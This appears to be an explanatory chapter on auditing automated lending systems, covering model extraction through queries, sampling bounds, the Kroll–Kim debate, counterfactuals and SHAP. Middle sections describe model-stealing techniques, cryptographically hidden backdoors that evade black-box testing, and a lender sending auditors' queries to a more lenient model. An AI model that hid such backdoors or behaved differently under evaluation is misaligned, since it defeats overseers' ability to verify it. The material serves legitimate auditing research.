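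### Recovering the whole formula

If Ana's lender returns scores, an evaluator can do much more than measure individual effects. Four queries are enough to recover every weight in the formula. The evaluator starts with Ana's application and raises each input by one unit in turn:

| Application | Income | Debt | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000 euros more income | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
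| 10,000 euros more debt | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| One more year | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The differences from Ana's score are +3, −2 and +1, which are the three weights. Applying them to her own inputs gives exactly her score, so the formula has no hidden constant. Finding the approval threshold, the score at which the lender starts to approve, takes a few more queries.

The evaluator can test the assumption that the formula simply adds up weighted inputs by predicting the score for a very different applicant, submitting the application and comparing the actual score with the prediction. A mismatch would show that the assumption is wrong. If the predictions keep matching, the evaluator in effect has white-box access and can calculate what would happen to any applicant without asking the lender again.

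Reconstructing a model from its inputs and outputs has been practical for a decade. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that it takes d + 1 queries to reconstruct a model with d inputs, one weight for each, and a constant. This came to an average of 41 queries across the data sets they tried. They also trained a decision tree, a model that works through a series of questions, on German credit data, put it on a commercial prediction service, and reconstructed it with 1,150 queries. They presented these results as attacks that companies should worry about, but a regulator could use the same techniques.

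### When the lender answers only yes or no

Without scores, the evaluator has to search for the points where the decision changes. They could first look for the lowest income that gets a loan for applicants who have no debt and have just moved in. If they start with a range of 0 to 10,000 euros and halve it with each query, they can place that income between 3,330 and 3,340 euros after about ten queries. The evaluator can find in the same way that someone with no income and no debt needs ten years at an address, and that someone who earns 5,000 euros and has just moved in can owe up to 25,000 euros and still get a loan.

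These three results give the evaluator the formula again, at a cost of around thirty queries instead of four. One thing remains unknown. The rule

6 × income − 4 × debt + 2 × years at address ≥ 20

produces exactly the same decisions as the lender's, so yes-or-no answers can't tell the two apart. This doesn't affect who gets a loan, but it would matter if the lender also used the score to set interest rates.

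Tramèr and colleagues measured a bigger loss on their models, which needed about 50 times as many queries when they returned only yes or no. Sometimes yes-or-no answers hide an effect completely. One version of Gemma in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* approved every mortgage application, but when it was asked for a rating from 0 to 9 instead, its ratings rose with the applicant's credit score.

It isn't always worth recovering the formula. For rules that add up weighted inputs, *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) compares the number of queries needed to recover the rule from yes-or-no answers with the number needed to estimate the gap between groups from random cases. The first grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, and the second roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. For an error of 2 percentage points, 1/ε² is 2,500, so an auditor should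 recover a rule with three inputs but sample from one with many thousands. An auditor can also learn less than the whole rule. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) points out that an auditor looking for unequal treatment needs to know only whether two cases get the same answer, not which answer they get.

Recovering neural networks from decisions alone is much harder. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered small image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Their copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of inputs, but those inputs were random numbers. The method also requires the evaluator to know the network's layout and to be able to submit any input, which a lender's application form would not allow. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model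 Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) adds that in deeper networks some units almost never switch on or off, and finding them can take an exponential number of queries. If a unit never switches, exact recovery is impossible. Full recovery is therefore realistic for simple models, but for large networks an evaluator has to settle for the other kinds of finding.

### When the evaluator has only records

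Many evaluators can't submit their own inputs to a system and have to work with observed cases. This can seriously limit their ability to separate the effects of different inputs. It matters little for estimating an approval gap, and may even help, since the records describe real applicants.

Suppose that in every file from Ana's lender, the applicant's years at their address equal their income in thousands of euros, and the score is always 4 × income − 2 × debt. A formula that gives income a weight of 3 and years a weight of 1 fits all the files, and so does one that gives income a weight of 4 and ignores years. A million files like these would not show whether the lender counts years at an address, but one query chosen so that the two numbers differ would. Real records are rarely this extreme, but inputs often rise and fall together, and the more closely they do, the more records it takes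 to separate their effects.

Records may also leave out things the lender knew. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains why this makes approval gaps hard to interpret. A lower approval rate for one group may reflect discrimination or a real difference in credit risk. Researchers try to separate the two by adjusting for risk factors, but an online lender may use thousands of inputs, and leaving some out can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is.

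Coots and colleagues obtained all the inputs that one American lending platform used, along with the repayment records for 79,251 loans. They reasoned that if a lender judges risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers got relatively good terms. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%, so women were apparently paying too much for the risk they posed. Interest rates alone would not have shown this. However, the platform withheld its risk scores from the researchers, and it had estimated applicants' race from surnames and addresses because it could not legally ask for it.

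### A language model as the auditor

In most of the work so far, a person decided what to measure. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an AI system could find problems with less direction. The models being tested predict medical outcomes, but they are of the same general types that lenders use.

The researchers trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, to predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

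- The model underestimates the risk for a subgroup, such as women with a particular stroke syndrome.
- A known risk factor has its effect reversed, so that being unconscious, for example, lowers the predicted risk.
- The risk jumps up or down at an arbitrary point, such as the age of 69.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which had flaws. In these 96 black-box runs, it could only write code to submit invented patients to the model being audited and get back its predictions. It also did six white-box runs on the two unaltered neural networks, in which it could read their weights as well as query them.

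It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, so the result is better described as 23 of 24 flaws found. It missed the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty perceiving where things are), the smallest of the reversals. It caught a reversal that affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious. A random sample would contain few such patients, but an auditor that chooses its own queries can make up as many as it needs.

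GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula for each model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' raw outputs, but they typically had well over a hundred terms, too many to take in at a glance. For the two neural networks, adding white-box access to the weights raised the figure only slightly, from 94.7% with queries alone to 95.1%.

GPT-6 Astra's other reports were less reliable. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these failures were real features of the models but were too small to count or were true only of some patients. For 15% of all the checkable reports, the researchers could not find the problem in the model. When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on unaltered models, and in 11 of those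 21 the researchers couldn't find the first problem listed. A regulator who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore can't assume that the first item is real, but can check each item with further queries.

The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. GPT-6 Astra received the models' raw outputs, which are far more informative than yes-or-no decisions. The instructions also named the three types of problem to look for, so the results don't show whether it would notice other types. A script written for the task by the people who planted the flaws found all 24.

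The researchers also asked for any surprising relationships in the unaltered models and checked them against data from patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. GPT-6 Astra could work out what the models computed, but testing whether the patterns were true required data on real patients.

### Honest answers, a stable model and a relevant sample

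All these findings apply only to the system that answered the queries. If a lender recognises an evaluator's applications and sends them to a more lenient model, four queries will exactly recover that model's formula instead of the one used for other applicants.

The model also has to behave the same way in the audit and when it makes decisions. An update can change its behavior, and so can the way a company runs it. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept models and test cases fixed and changed only how computers carried out the calculations. Small changes in rounding had little effect. On one graphics chip, they altered 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions, all close to the threshold, and changed none of the main fairness test results.

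Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu compressed a second language model that classified people as employed or not, it selected 54% of them instead of 45%. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the compressed model passed a test with a 5-point limit that the original had failed. But when the researchers made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed one failed too, so it had not clearly become fairer. An auditor therefore needs to record how the model was running as well as which model it was.

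Finally, the cases have to resemble the people the evaluator wants to know about. Suppose everyone who applies to Ana's lender earns 3,000 euros a month and owes 10,000, so the lender approves only those who have lived at their address for at least three years. If 80% of citizens and 30% of recent immigrants meet that condition, the approval gap is 50 points. An evaluator who invents applicants and gives both groups the same spread of years will find no gap. That result is correct for the invented applicants, but it doesn't describe what happens to the people who apply.

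## Why Kroll and colleagues say testing is not enough

Four queries were enough to recover the formula of Ana's lender, but they would have missed an exception to it. Suppose someone at the lender adds a line to the program that refuses everybody who lives on one street, whatever their score. The evaluator's four applications all gave Ana's address, which is on a different street, so the added line would not have changed their results. The evaluator would then predict approvals for people on that street whom the program refuses.

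In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues use possibilities like this to argue that nobody should rely on testing alone. They are computer scientists and lawyers, and they were mainly arguing against the view, then dominant among legal scholars, that organisations should make their decision systems transparent, most obviously by publishing the source code. They hold that outside testing and published code both give too little assurance, and that organisations should build systems that produce proof of how decisions were made.

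### More inputs than anyone can test

In programming, an invariant is a fact about a program's behaviour that holds for every possible input, such as "the applicant's street never affects the decision". Kroll and colleagues want overseers to be able to establish such facts, but argue that tests can't do so because an evaluator can run only a limited number of them, and most decision programs accept far more inputs than that. The program may treat an untested input differently from the tested ones, even if the inputs differ only slightly.

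The number of possible inputs is manageable for Ana's lender. If it accepts incomes up to 10,000 euros in steps of 10, debts up to 100,000 euros in steps of 100, and up to 50 years at an address, there are about 51 million possible applications. A computer that answers a million queries a second could get through them all in under a minute. But every extra yes-or-no question on the form doubles the number:

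| Yes-or-no inputs | Possible applications | Time at a million queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 billion billion | 36,500 years |

COMPAS, with its 130-odd factors, is far beyond the bottom of this table.

A program can also realistically treat some untested input differently. Volkswagen, for example, designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. Such differences can also be accidental. Kroll and colleagues describe a medical radiation device that went into use based on its manufacturer's claims, although a subtle bug allowed it to give unsafe doses. Six accidents followed, and three people died.

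### Finding one applicant in 10,000

The fewer people an exception affects, the less likely an evaluator is to find it. Suppose 1 applicant in 10,000 lives on the excluded street and would otherwise get a loan. An evaluator who makes 1,000 random queries has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding the exception.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of random queries needed as

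ln(1/η) / ε

where ε is the frequency of the exception and η is the chance of missing it that the evaluator will accept. For a 95% chance of success, η is 0.05 and the answer is about 30,000. An evaluator who has only observed cases, from a lender that handles 2,000 applications a month, would have to collect them for 15 months.

Srivastava considers exceptions scattered among the possible inputs without any pattern. In that case, earlier answers don't help in choosing the next query, and each new query has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exception. A thousand carefully chosen queries have at most a 10% chance of finding one, which is hardly better than a thousand random queries.

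But an exception written by a person or learned from data usually has some pattern. An evaluator who suspects the lender of avoiding certain streets can submit one well-qualified applicant from each. In a town with 3,000 streets, those 3,000 queries are certain to find the exception, while 30,000 random ones would miss it one time in twenty. This works only if the evaluator thinks to test streets, and the same queries would be useless for finding an exception that targets a particular employer's staff.

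An exception can be much harder to find when someone deliberately hides it. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a person with a secret key can switch on a behaviour that an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of detecting. For instance, a corrupt employee could make the program approve any application whose reference number passes a secret check, and then sell suitable numbers. Security experts call this a back door. Kroll and colleagues mention one in Juniper's security devices that went unnoticed for years, although experts had reviewed the products.

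As with approval gaps, the results can mislead if the test applicants differ from the real ones. For example, the lender's exception might affect 1 in 10,000 of the evaluator's test applicants but 1 in 5 applicants at the branch next to the excluded street. By Srivastava's formula, any estimate of that branch's rate of wrongful refusals based on 1,000 tests would then, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

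### What reading the program adds

Kroll and colleagues call black-box evaluation the least powerful of the available methods for understanding and verifying a system. Anyone with white-box access can run all the tests an outsider can, and can also use the code to decide which ones are worth running. An evaluator who reads the lender's program will see the line that makes an exception for one street and can confirm it with a single application. If the program contains no other exceptions, the evaluator also knows that all other applications go through the same formula, so there is no need to test the other 2,999 streets.

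Kroll and colleagues distinguish static analysis, which is reading code without running it, from dynamic testing, which is running a program to see what it does. They think the two work best together. Static analysis can group inputs that the program treats alike, so a dynamic test of one input covers its whole group. The evaluator can also test parts of the program separately, which is much easier than testing the whole.

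This ranking assumes that someone can understand the system's internals. When GPT-6 Astra audited Liu and Yang's neural networks, reading the weights barely improved its formulas, because nothing in a list of weights refers explicitly to a street. Srivastava's calculations for white-box access likewise depend on a probe, a tool that reads from the model's internal state whether an exception is active. A probe half as good needs four times as many cases for the same accuracy. In these calculations, only the white-box evaluator may sample from real decisions, so part of its advantage comes from better cases rather than from access to the internals.

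### Why publishing the code isn't enough

Kroll and colleagues rank white-box testing above black-box testing, but they argue that publishing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an organisation to account.

Reading source code is insufficient partly because people misread it. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, resulted from a common programming error in software whose code anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding that type of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were designed to recognise.

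The same code can also behave differently in different environments. A program may use the time of day to generate random numbers, or use functions from other software that changes from one version to the next. An evaluator who has the lender's code but a different version of that other software may get different decisions. Activity logs are of limited help, because someone can rewrite a log as easily as any other file. And if the lender relies on machine learning, an evaluator can learn little from the source code without the model's weights.

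Random choices create another problem, because any result the draw could have produced looks legitimate afterwards. Suppose a lender picks one in a hundred applications at random for extra checks, and Ana's is among them. The draw in the published code may be fair, but a manager could have rerun it until Ana's name came up, and a computer can run thousands of draws in minutes. Some systems also change while in use. If a model updates itself after every decision, the version the company publishes is already out of date.

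Kroll and colleagues think an organisation need not publish a rule, because it can prove certain facts about the rule while keeping it secret. They also think publication can do harm. Tax cheats who know which entries trigger an inspection will change those entries, and a lender may have trade secrets and other customers' data to protect. They acknowledge that the risk of gaming varies, because people are more likely to manipulate inputs that are easy to change. An applicant could overstate her years at an address more easily than she could raise her income.

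Several of these objections concern making the code public, and they are much weaker if a lender gives it confidentially to a regulator. Confidential disclosure would not help tax cheats, for example. The argument about machine learning is a reason to give the regulator the model's weights as well as the code. But a regulator can still miss a bug like Heartbleed, and it still needs a way to confirm that the program it received is the one that refused Ana. This second problem matters most to her, because the law entitles her to an account of the procedure "actually applied".

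### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Kroll and colleagues also appeal to two results from the theory of computation, which they present as "the fundamental limit of testing". The first is that no single method can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will return an answer and stop or get stuck in a loop and run for ever.

Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no checker can solve the halting problem, which is to predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or loop for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would loop, so the checker would be wrong either way.

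Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as refusing at least one applicant. Suppose a checker could detect this property in any program. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A and then, if A stops, refuses whoever applied. The new program would refuse applicants if and only if A stops, so checking it would reveal whether A stops. Turing had proved that no method can do this for every A.

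People can sometimes be sure what a program does even if nobody designed it with oversight in mind. Nobody designed the formula Ana's lender uses that way, but anyone who reads it can see that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, because the formula multiplies income by a positive number. This is a counterexample to Kroll and colleagues' claim that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its makers designed it to guarantee that property. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular fact about a particular program.

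Rice's theorem also has little bearing on a fixed decision model. If a model always returns an answer and has a finite number of possible inputs, an evaluator can in principle try them all. With 60 yes-or-no inputs, this would take about 36,500 years at a million tests per second, so it is impractical, but only because there are so many combinations to test. A faster computer would shorten that time, whereas no computer can get around Rice's theorem. Kroll and colleagues conflate the two problems in a footnote, where they cite Rice's proof as the formal version of their claim that programmers can't test every input.

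Rice's theorem also gives no reason to prefer white-box access, since it applies equally to a checker that reads the code. The argument about untested inputs distinguishes outsiders from insiders, and it doesn't need the theorem. Kroll and colleagues add that testing can establish invariants for restricted classes of programs, especially if programmers write those programs with testing in mind.

Others still draw the broader conclusion. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teaching, applies Rice's theorem to automated content moderation, code review and the checking of AI behaviour, and concludes that their guarantees "can never be total". That is true of a tool advertised as working on every possible program, but not of a proof for one program, and a regulator who believed it might reject a valid proof. Fox's more cautious *On Formally Undecidable Traits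 of Intelligent Machines* (2024) examines whether one could prove that an arbitrary intelligent machine has a trait such as being moral. It finds that Rice's theorem does not settle this in general, so such proofs are not necessarily impossible.

### What a thousand clean tests are worth

A regulator often doesn't need certainty. To decide whether a lender breaks a rule often enough to justify an investigation, it may need only a bound on the violation rate, which random tests can provide.

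Suppose the lender publishes its formula and promises a loan to everyone who scores at least 10. An evaluator submits n random applications that score 10 or more, and the lender approves them all. If the lender were refusing a fraction p of such applicants, the chance of n approvals in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the lender refuses less than about 3/n of qualifying applicants. That limit is 0.3% after 1,000 approvals and 0.01% after 30,000.

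As with an approval gap, a model with more inputs doesn't need a larger sample. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the same 3/n rule to set the upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced, even though a drug could interact with patients' bodies in more ways than anyone can test. Kroll and colleagues are right that such evidence is not proof, but authorities approve medicines based on it.

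The rule gives a much weaker guarantee for small groups. Suppose 3,000 random tests find no errors, so the overall limit on the error rate is 0.1%. A group that makes up 1% of applicants will account for only about 30 of those tests, so the limit for that group is 3/30, or 10%. The lender could be wrongly refusing almost one in ten of the group's members without contradicting the overall result, because those people would make up less than 0.1% of all applicants.

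An evaluator who can choose the queries can submit 3,000 applications from that group alone and bring its limit down to 0.1% as well. With only observed cases, the evaluator would need about 300,000 records. Drug researchers also calculate separate limits by age and gender, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and running 3,000 tests on each would take over 3 million tests. With 100 groups and 95% confidence for each, the evaluator could also expect up to five limits to be wrong by chance.

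The people on the excluded street are even worse off. If they make up 1 in 10,000 applicants, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests include none of them, and nobody would think to list them as a group. A limit of 1 in 10,000 reassures a regulator, but a lender with a million qualified applicants could still be breaking its promise to 100 of them. None of those 100 could tell from the test results that the lender had wronged them.

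The rule also applies only if the evaluator can recognise each violation on its own. An evaluator can tell from a single case that a refusal despite a score of 12 breaks the lender's promise, but can find a gap in approval rates only by comparing groups.

### Kim's reply

Pauline Kim, an American professor of employment law, defends those comparisons in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues in the online edition of the same law review. Her main argument is that the causes of discrimination often lie outside the code, so even a perfectly designed program can discriminate, and the only way to find out is to look at the actual outcomes.

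Kim questions a technique that Kroll and colleagues recommend. A hiring model that has learned from biased data may rate women as poor candidates, recommend mostly men, and never receive evidence that it is wrong. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the employer hire a few low-rated candidates at random and correct the model if they do better than expected. Kim replies that this works only if the measure of performance is fair. If prejudiced supervisors rate the new employees, or harassment makes it hard for women to do their jobs, the women hired at random will also get poor ratings, which will seem to confirm the model's original mistake.

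Kim adds that banks would have to lend to randomly chosen applicants, which they may not want to do. Her objection about ratings is somewhat weaker for loans than for jobs, because repayment is a recorded fact rather than a supervisor's opinion. Repayment can still reflect unfair treatment, since charging one group higher interest may cause more of its members to default.

Her second example is a technique that requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Someone has to decide what makes two people similar and then measure it. An employer may sincerely want to compare candidates on leadership, but if its managers tend to see leadership in men, the model will satisfy the requirement and still put women at a disadvantage.

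Kim extends the argument in a more recent article. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), she argues that no predictive model can guarantee unbiased results, because the same model can have different effects depending on where and how an employer uses it. Her example of bias from historical data is Amazon's screening model, which marked down applicants from women's colleges because it had learned from the records of a largely male workforce. Removing applicants' sex from the data would not necessarily have prevented this, because the college could serve as a proxy for it.

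### Whether an employer may act on an audit

The two sides also disagree about American law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates and the city feared a discrimination suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination against those who had done well, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable if it had used the results.

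Kroll and colleagues infer that an organisation that finds a biased result in an audit "may be legally barred from revising processes" to correct it. That would make audits much less useful, and they give it as a further reason to design systems to be fair from the start. Kim considers this a misreading. The firefighters had spent months and their own money preparing for a test whose rules the city had announced, and the city then took the results away from identifiable people. An employer that changes its model for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone in particular.

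Kim supports this with two later decisions. In one, a white police officer sued Buffalo for replacing its promotion exam, which the city had done partly to avoid claims from minority officers. In the other, Mount Vernon let a list of candidates for promotion expire while its lawyers looked into complaints about the list. Both cities won. The *Ricci* majority also wrote that employers may consider how to make a test fair before giving it, which Kim takes to include redesigning the next one.

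Kim's argument is stronger for future decisions, but Kroll and colleagues have a point that *Ricci* remains an obstacle for an organisation that wants to undo results it has already announced. An employer that learns of the bias only after choosing its candidates can change the model for the next round, but it can't safely reverse the choices on grounds of race. Kim's analysis covers employment law, although she expects its principles to apply more widely.

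### Different facts need different evidence

Apart from the law, Kroll and colleagues disagree with Kim less than it first appears. They say that their tools can work alongside auditing, and that no fixed rules can guarantee compliance with discrimination law. They accept that fairness depends on context and that somebody often has to review it after the decisions are made. Kim agrees that designing systems not to discriminate is by far preferable, and that an audit alone can't identify precisely when and how discrimination occurs.

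Much of the remaining difference comes from the different facts they want to establish. A proof could settle whether a program has an exception for one street, because that is a fact about the program alone. An audit of approval gaps would almost certainly miss the exception, which changes the overall approval rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

An approval gap depends on the applicants as well as the program. In the earlier example of citizens and recent immigrants, the lender could prove that its program never reads an applicant's nationality, and the gap would still be 50 points. If the next year's immigrant applicants had lived at their addresses longer, the gap would shrink without any change to the code. As Kim argues, a regulator concerned about this gap needs the outcomes, which no proof about the program alone can replace.

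## From a difference in outputs to a reason

Ana's lender refuses her application when it lists four years at her address and approves it when it lists five, so the extra year changes the decision. Kroll and colleagues accept that black-box tests can find such differences but argue that the tests reveal very little about why the differences exist.

They give three possible causes, each of which could produce this pair of results:

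- **Special-case logic.** Someone wrote a line into the program that refuses applicants with exactly four years at their address.
- **Different decision categories.** The two applications fall on either side of an ordinary boundary. This is what happens with the lender's formula, which gives them scores of 9 and 10.
- **High sensitivity.** The program gives years at an address so much weight that one more year moves an applicant from far below the threshold to far above it.

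An evaluator who can keep submitting applications can often tell these causes apart. If the lender approves the application with three years, refuses it with four and approves it with five, a special case is likely. If the lender discloses scores, a 1-point rise suggests an ordinary boundary and a 50-point rise suggests high sensitivity. Kroll and colleagues are right about a single pair of results, but "very little" is too strong when the evaluator can choose many queries.

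Finding the reason for a difference in outputs is harder when an evaluator can't explore the system freely. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of online advertising in which researchers changed attributes such as gender and saw different job advertisements. The study showed that the change caused the difference, but not how, or whether the result would hold beyond the data collected.

### Three true answers for Ana

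Even with the whole formula, it isn't obvious what to tell Ana. Any one of these changes would have brought her score up to 10:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of 4,000 euros a month instead of 3,000 | 12 − 4 + 2 = 10 |
| Debt of 5,000 euros instead of 20,000 | 9 − 1 + 2 = 10 |
| Five years at her address instead of two | 9 − 4 + 5 = 10 |

Many combinations would also have changed the decision, such as 500 euros more a month together with 7,500 euros less debt. All of these statements are true, and the outputs give no basis for calling any one of them the reason. The lender refused Ana because the total was too low, and all three terms went into the total.

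Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a person got one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have got another score if those inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and would have got a loan with £45,000. To choose among the many possible statements, they search for the smallest change that reaches the target. The search minimises

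λ × (new score − target score)² + distance from the original inputs

where a larger λ makes missing the target more costly. To measure distance, they divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies from person to person, and add up the results. This measure tends to favour changing only one or two inputs, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

The change the search picks for Ana depends on the other applicants. Suppose their incomes typically vary by 1,000 euros, their debts by 10,000 euros and their time at an address by four years. The distances are then 1 for the change in income, 1.5 for debt and 0.75 for time at an address, so the search picks time at an address. If time at an address typically varies by only two years, its distance doubles to 1.5 and the search picks income, even though the lender's formula and Ana's circumstances are the same.

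Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. When they didn't adjust for how much each input varies, the search returned impossible grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. With the adjustment, it produced sensible statements for five students. According to these statements, the two Black students among them would have got an average prediction if they had both scored higher on the exam and been white.

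The statements for the three white students mentioned only the exam, although the same network had evaluated all five students. A person whose explanation leaves out race therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use race.

### The case for stopping at a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues argue that a true statement of what would have changed the result can be a sufficient explanation, without describing how the model works. They draw on philosophical work about knowledge. If a woman would stop trusting a colleague if she learned that he isn't a Capricorn, his star sign explains her trust, even though it is a bad reason to trust him. In the same way, Ana's income can explain the lender's decision whether or not the lender should have considered it.

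Wachter and colleagues also argue that counterfactuals are practical. A large network can have more than ten million weights, while people can hold about seven items in working memory, so a layperson may be unable to use a full account of the network. A counterfactual fits in one sentence, and the lender can provide it without publishing its model. Wachter and colleagues would give people counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals, and often several different ones instead of only the closest.

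This is convincing if Ana wants a loan next year, but less so if she wants to contest the refusal, because different counterfactuals are usually useful for that. Huang and Grote point out that advice for the future has to concern things a person can change, and people mostly can't change the inputs a decision-maker isn't allowed to use, such as race or age.

Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but the employer would also have hired him if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to demand a review on the ground of race, even though a different race isn't the smallest change. But he first has to find out that his race made a difference, and the employer has little reason to tell him.

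A decision-maker can pick whichever true counterfactuals suit it, a risk that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whom Huang and Grote cite, call "explanation hacking." Ana's lender could mention income in every refusal letter and never mention how long applicants have lived at their address, and every letter would be accurate.

Providing every relevant counterfactual is difficult too. A model might still reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Ruling out such effects requires testing every combination of attributes, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more attributes are considered. Huang and Grote suggest letting affected people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. Kenji could then test the change he suspects matters.

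Some cases also need evidence from outside the model. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. For a discrimination claim, it matters that a better test result would have got him an interview. Huang and Grote note that he would also have to show that his illness caused the bad result and had little effect on how well he could do the job.

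### How LIME and SHAP produce reasons

Feature attribution gives each input a number instead of describing a change. The number is supposed to represent that input's part in the result. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, can work from inputs and outputs alone.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near one person. For Ana, an evaluator would:

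1. make up many applications similar to hers by changing her inputs at random
2. submit them to the lender's model and record the outputs
3. find the weighted sum of inputs that best matches those outputs
4. report the weights as the explanation.

If the lender returns scores, LIME recovers the weights in its formula, which are 3, −2 and 1. If the lender returns only decisions, the result depends on how far the made-up applications differ from Ana's. Suppose each input differs from hers by at most 0.4 units. The highest possible score is then 9.4, so the lender refuses every application and all the weights are zero. With larger differences, the lender would approve some applications and the weights would no longer all be zero. Because LIME generates the applications at random, two runs can also give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty,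 among others.

SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from the average output for a chosen group of people, called the background. Then, one input at a time, it replaces the background values with Ana's and records how much the output changes. These changes depend on the order in which the inputs are replaced, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. Three inputs have 6 orders, but the number grows so fast that practical versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the average from a sample.

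For a formula that simply adds up weighted inputs, the order makes no difference. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the result as

weight × (the person's value − the average value)

The table of reasons for refusal under American credit law used two comparison groups, and they can serve as backgrounds here. Applicants overall had an average income of 3, debt of 1.5 and 6 years at their address. Those who only just passed had averages of 4, 2.5 and 3. Ana's SHAP values are then:

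| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | −3 |
| Debt | −1 | +1 |
| Years at address | −4 | −1 |
| Total | −5 | −3 |

As with the American notices, the main reason depends on the comparison group. Here even the direction can change, since Ana's debt counts against her in one column and for her in the other. Both columns are correct, so a lender that reports SHAP values without naming the background has left out information Ana needs to understand them.

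### Attributions can be no better than guessing

People often read an attribution as advice. Income has a value of 0 in the first column only because Ana earns exactly the average. Another 1,000 euros a month would have got her the loan, so it would be wrong to read the 0 as meaning that income didn't matter.

The problem is worse for more flexible models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and the average output. It is linear if, in a model whose inputs don't interact, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, have both properties.

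Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a method can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to small changes in a given person's data. The proof assumes a type of model that can represent functions made of a few straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives Ana a score of 7 and applicants an average score of 12. Completeness requires her SHAP value for income to be 7 − 12 = −5. If she earned a little more, her score might rise to 11 or fall to 3. Her SHAP value is −5 in both cases, as long as other applicants' scores keep the average at 12. It compares her score with the average but doesn't show whether earning more would raise or lower it.

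The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near Ana and any attribution, some model has both, because one can adjust the model's behaviour far from her until the attribution has the required value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even in one very simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models.

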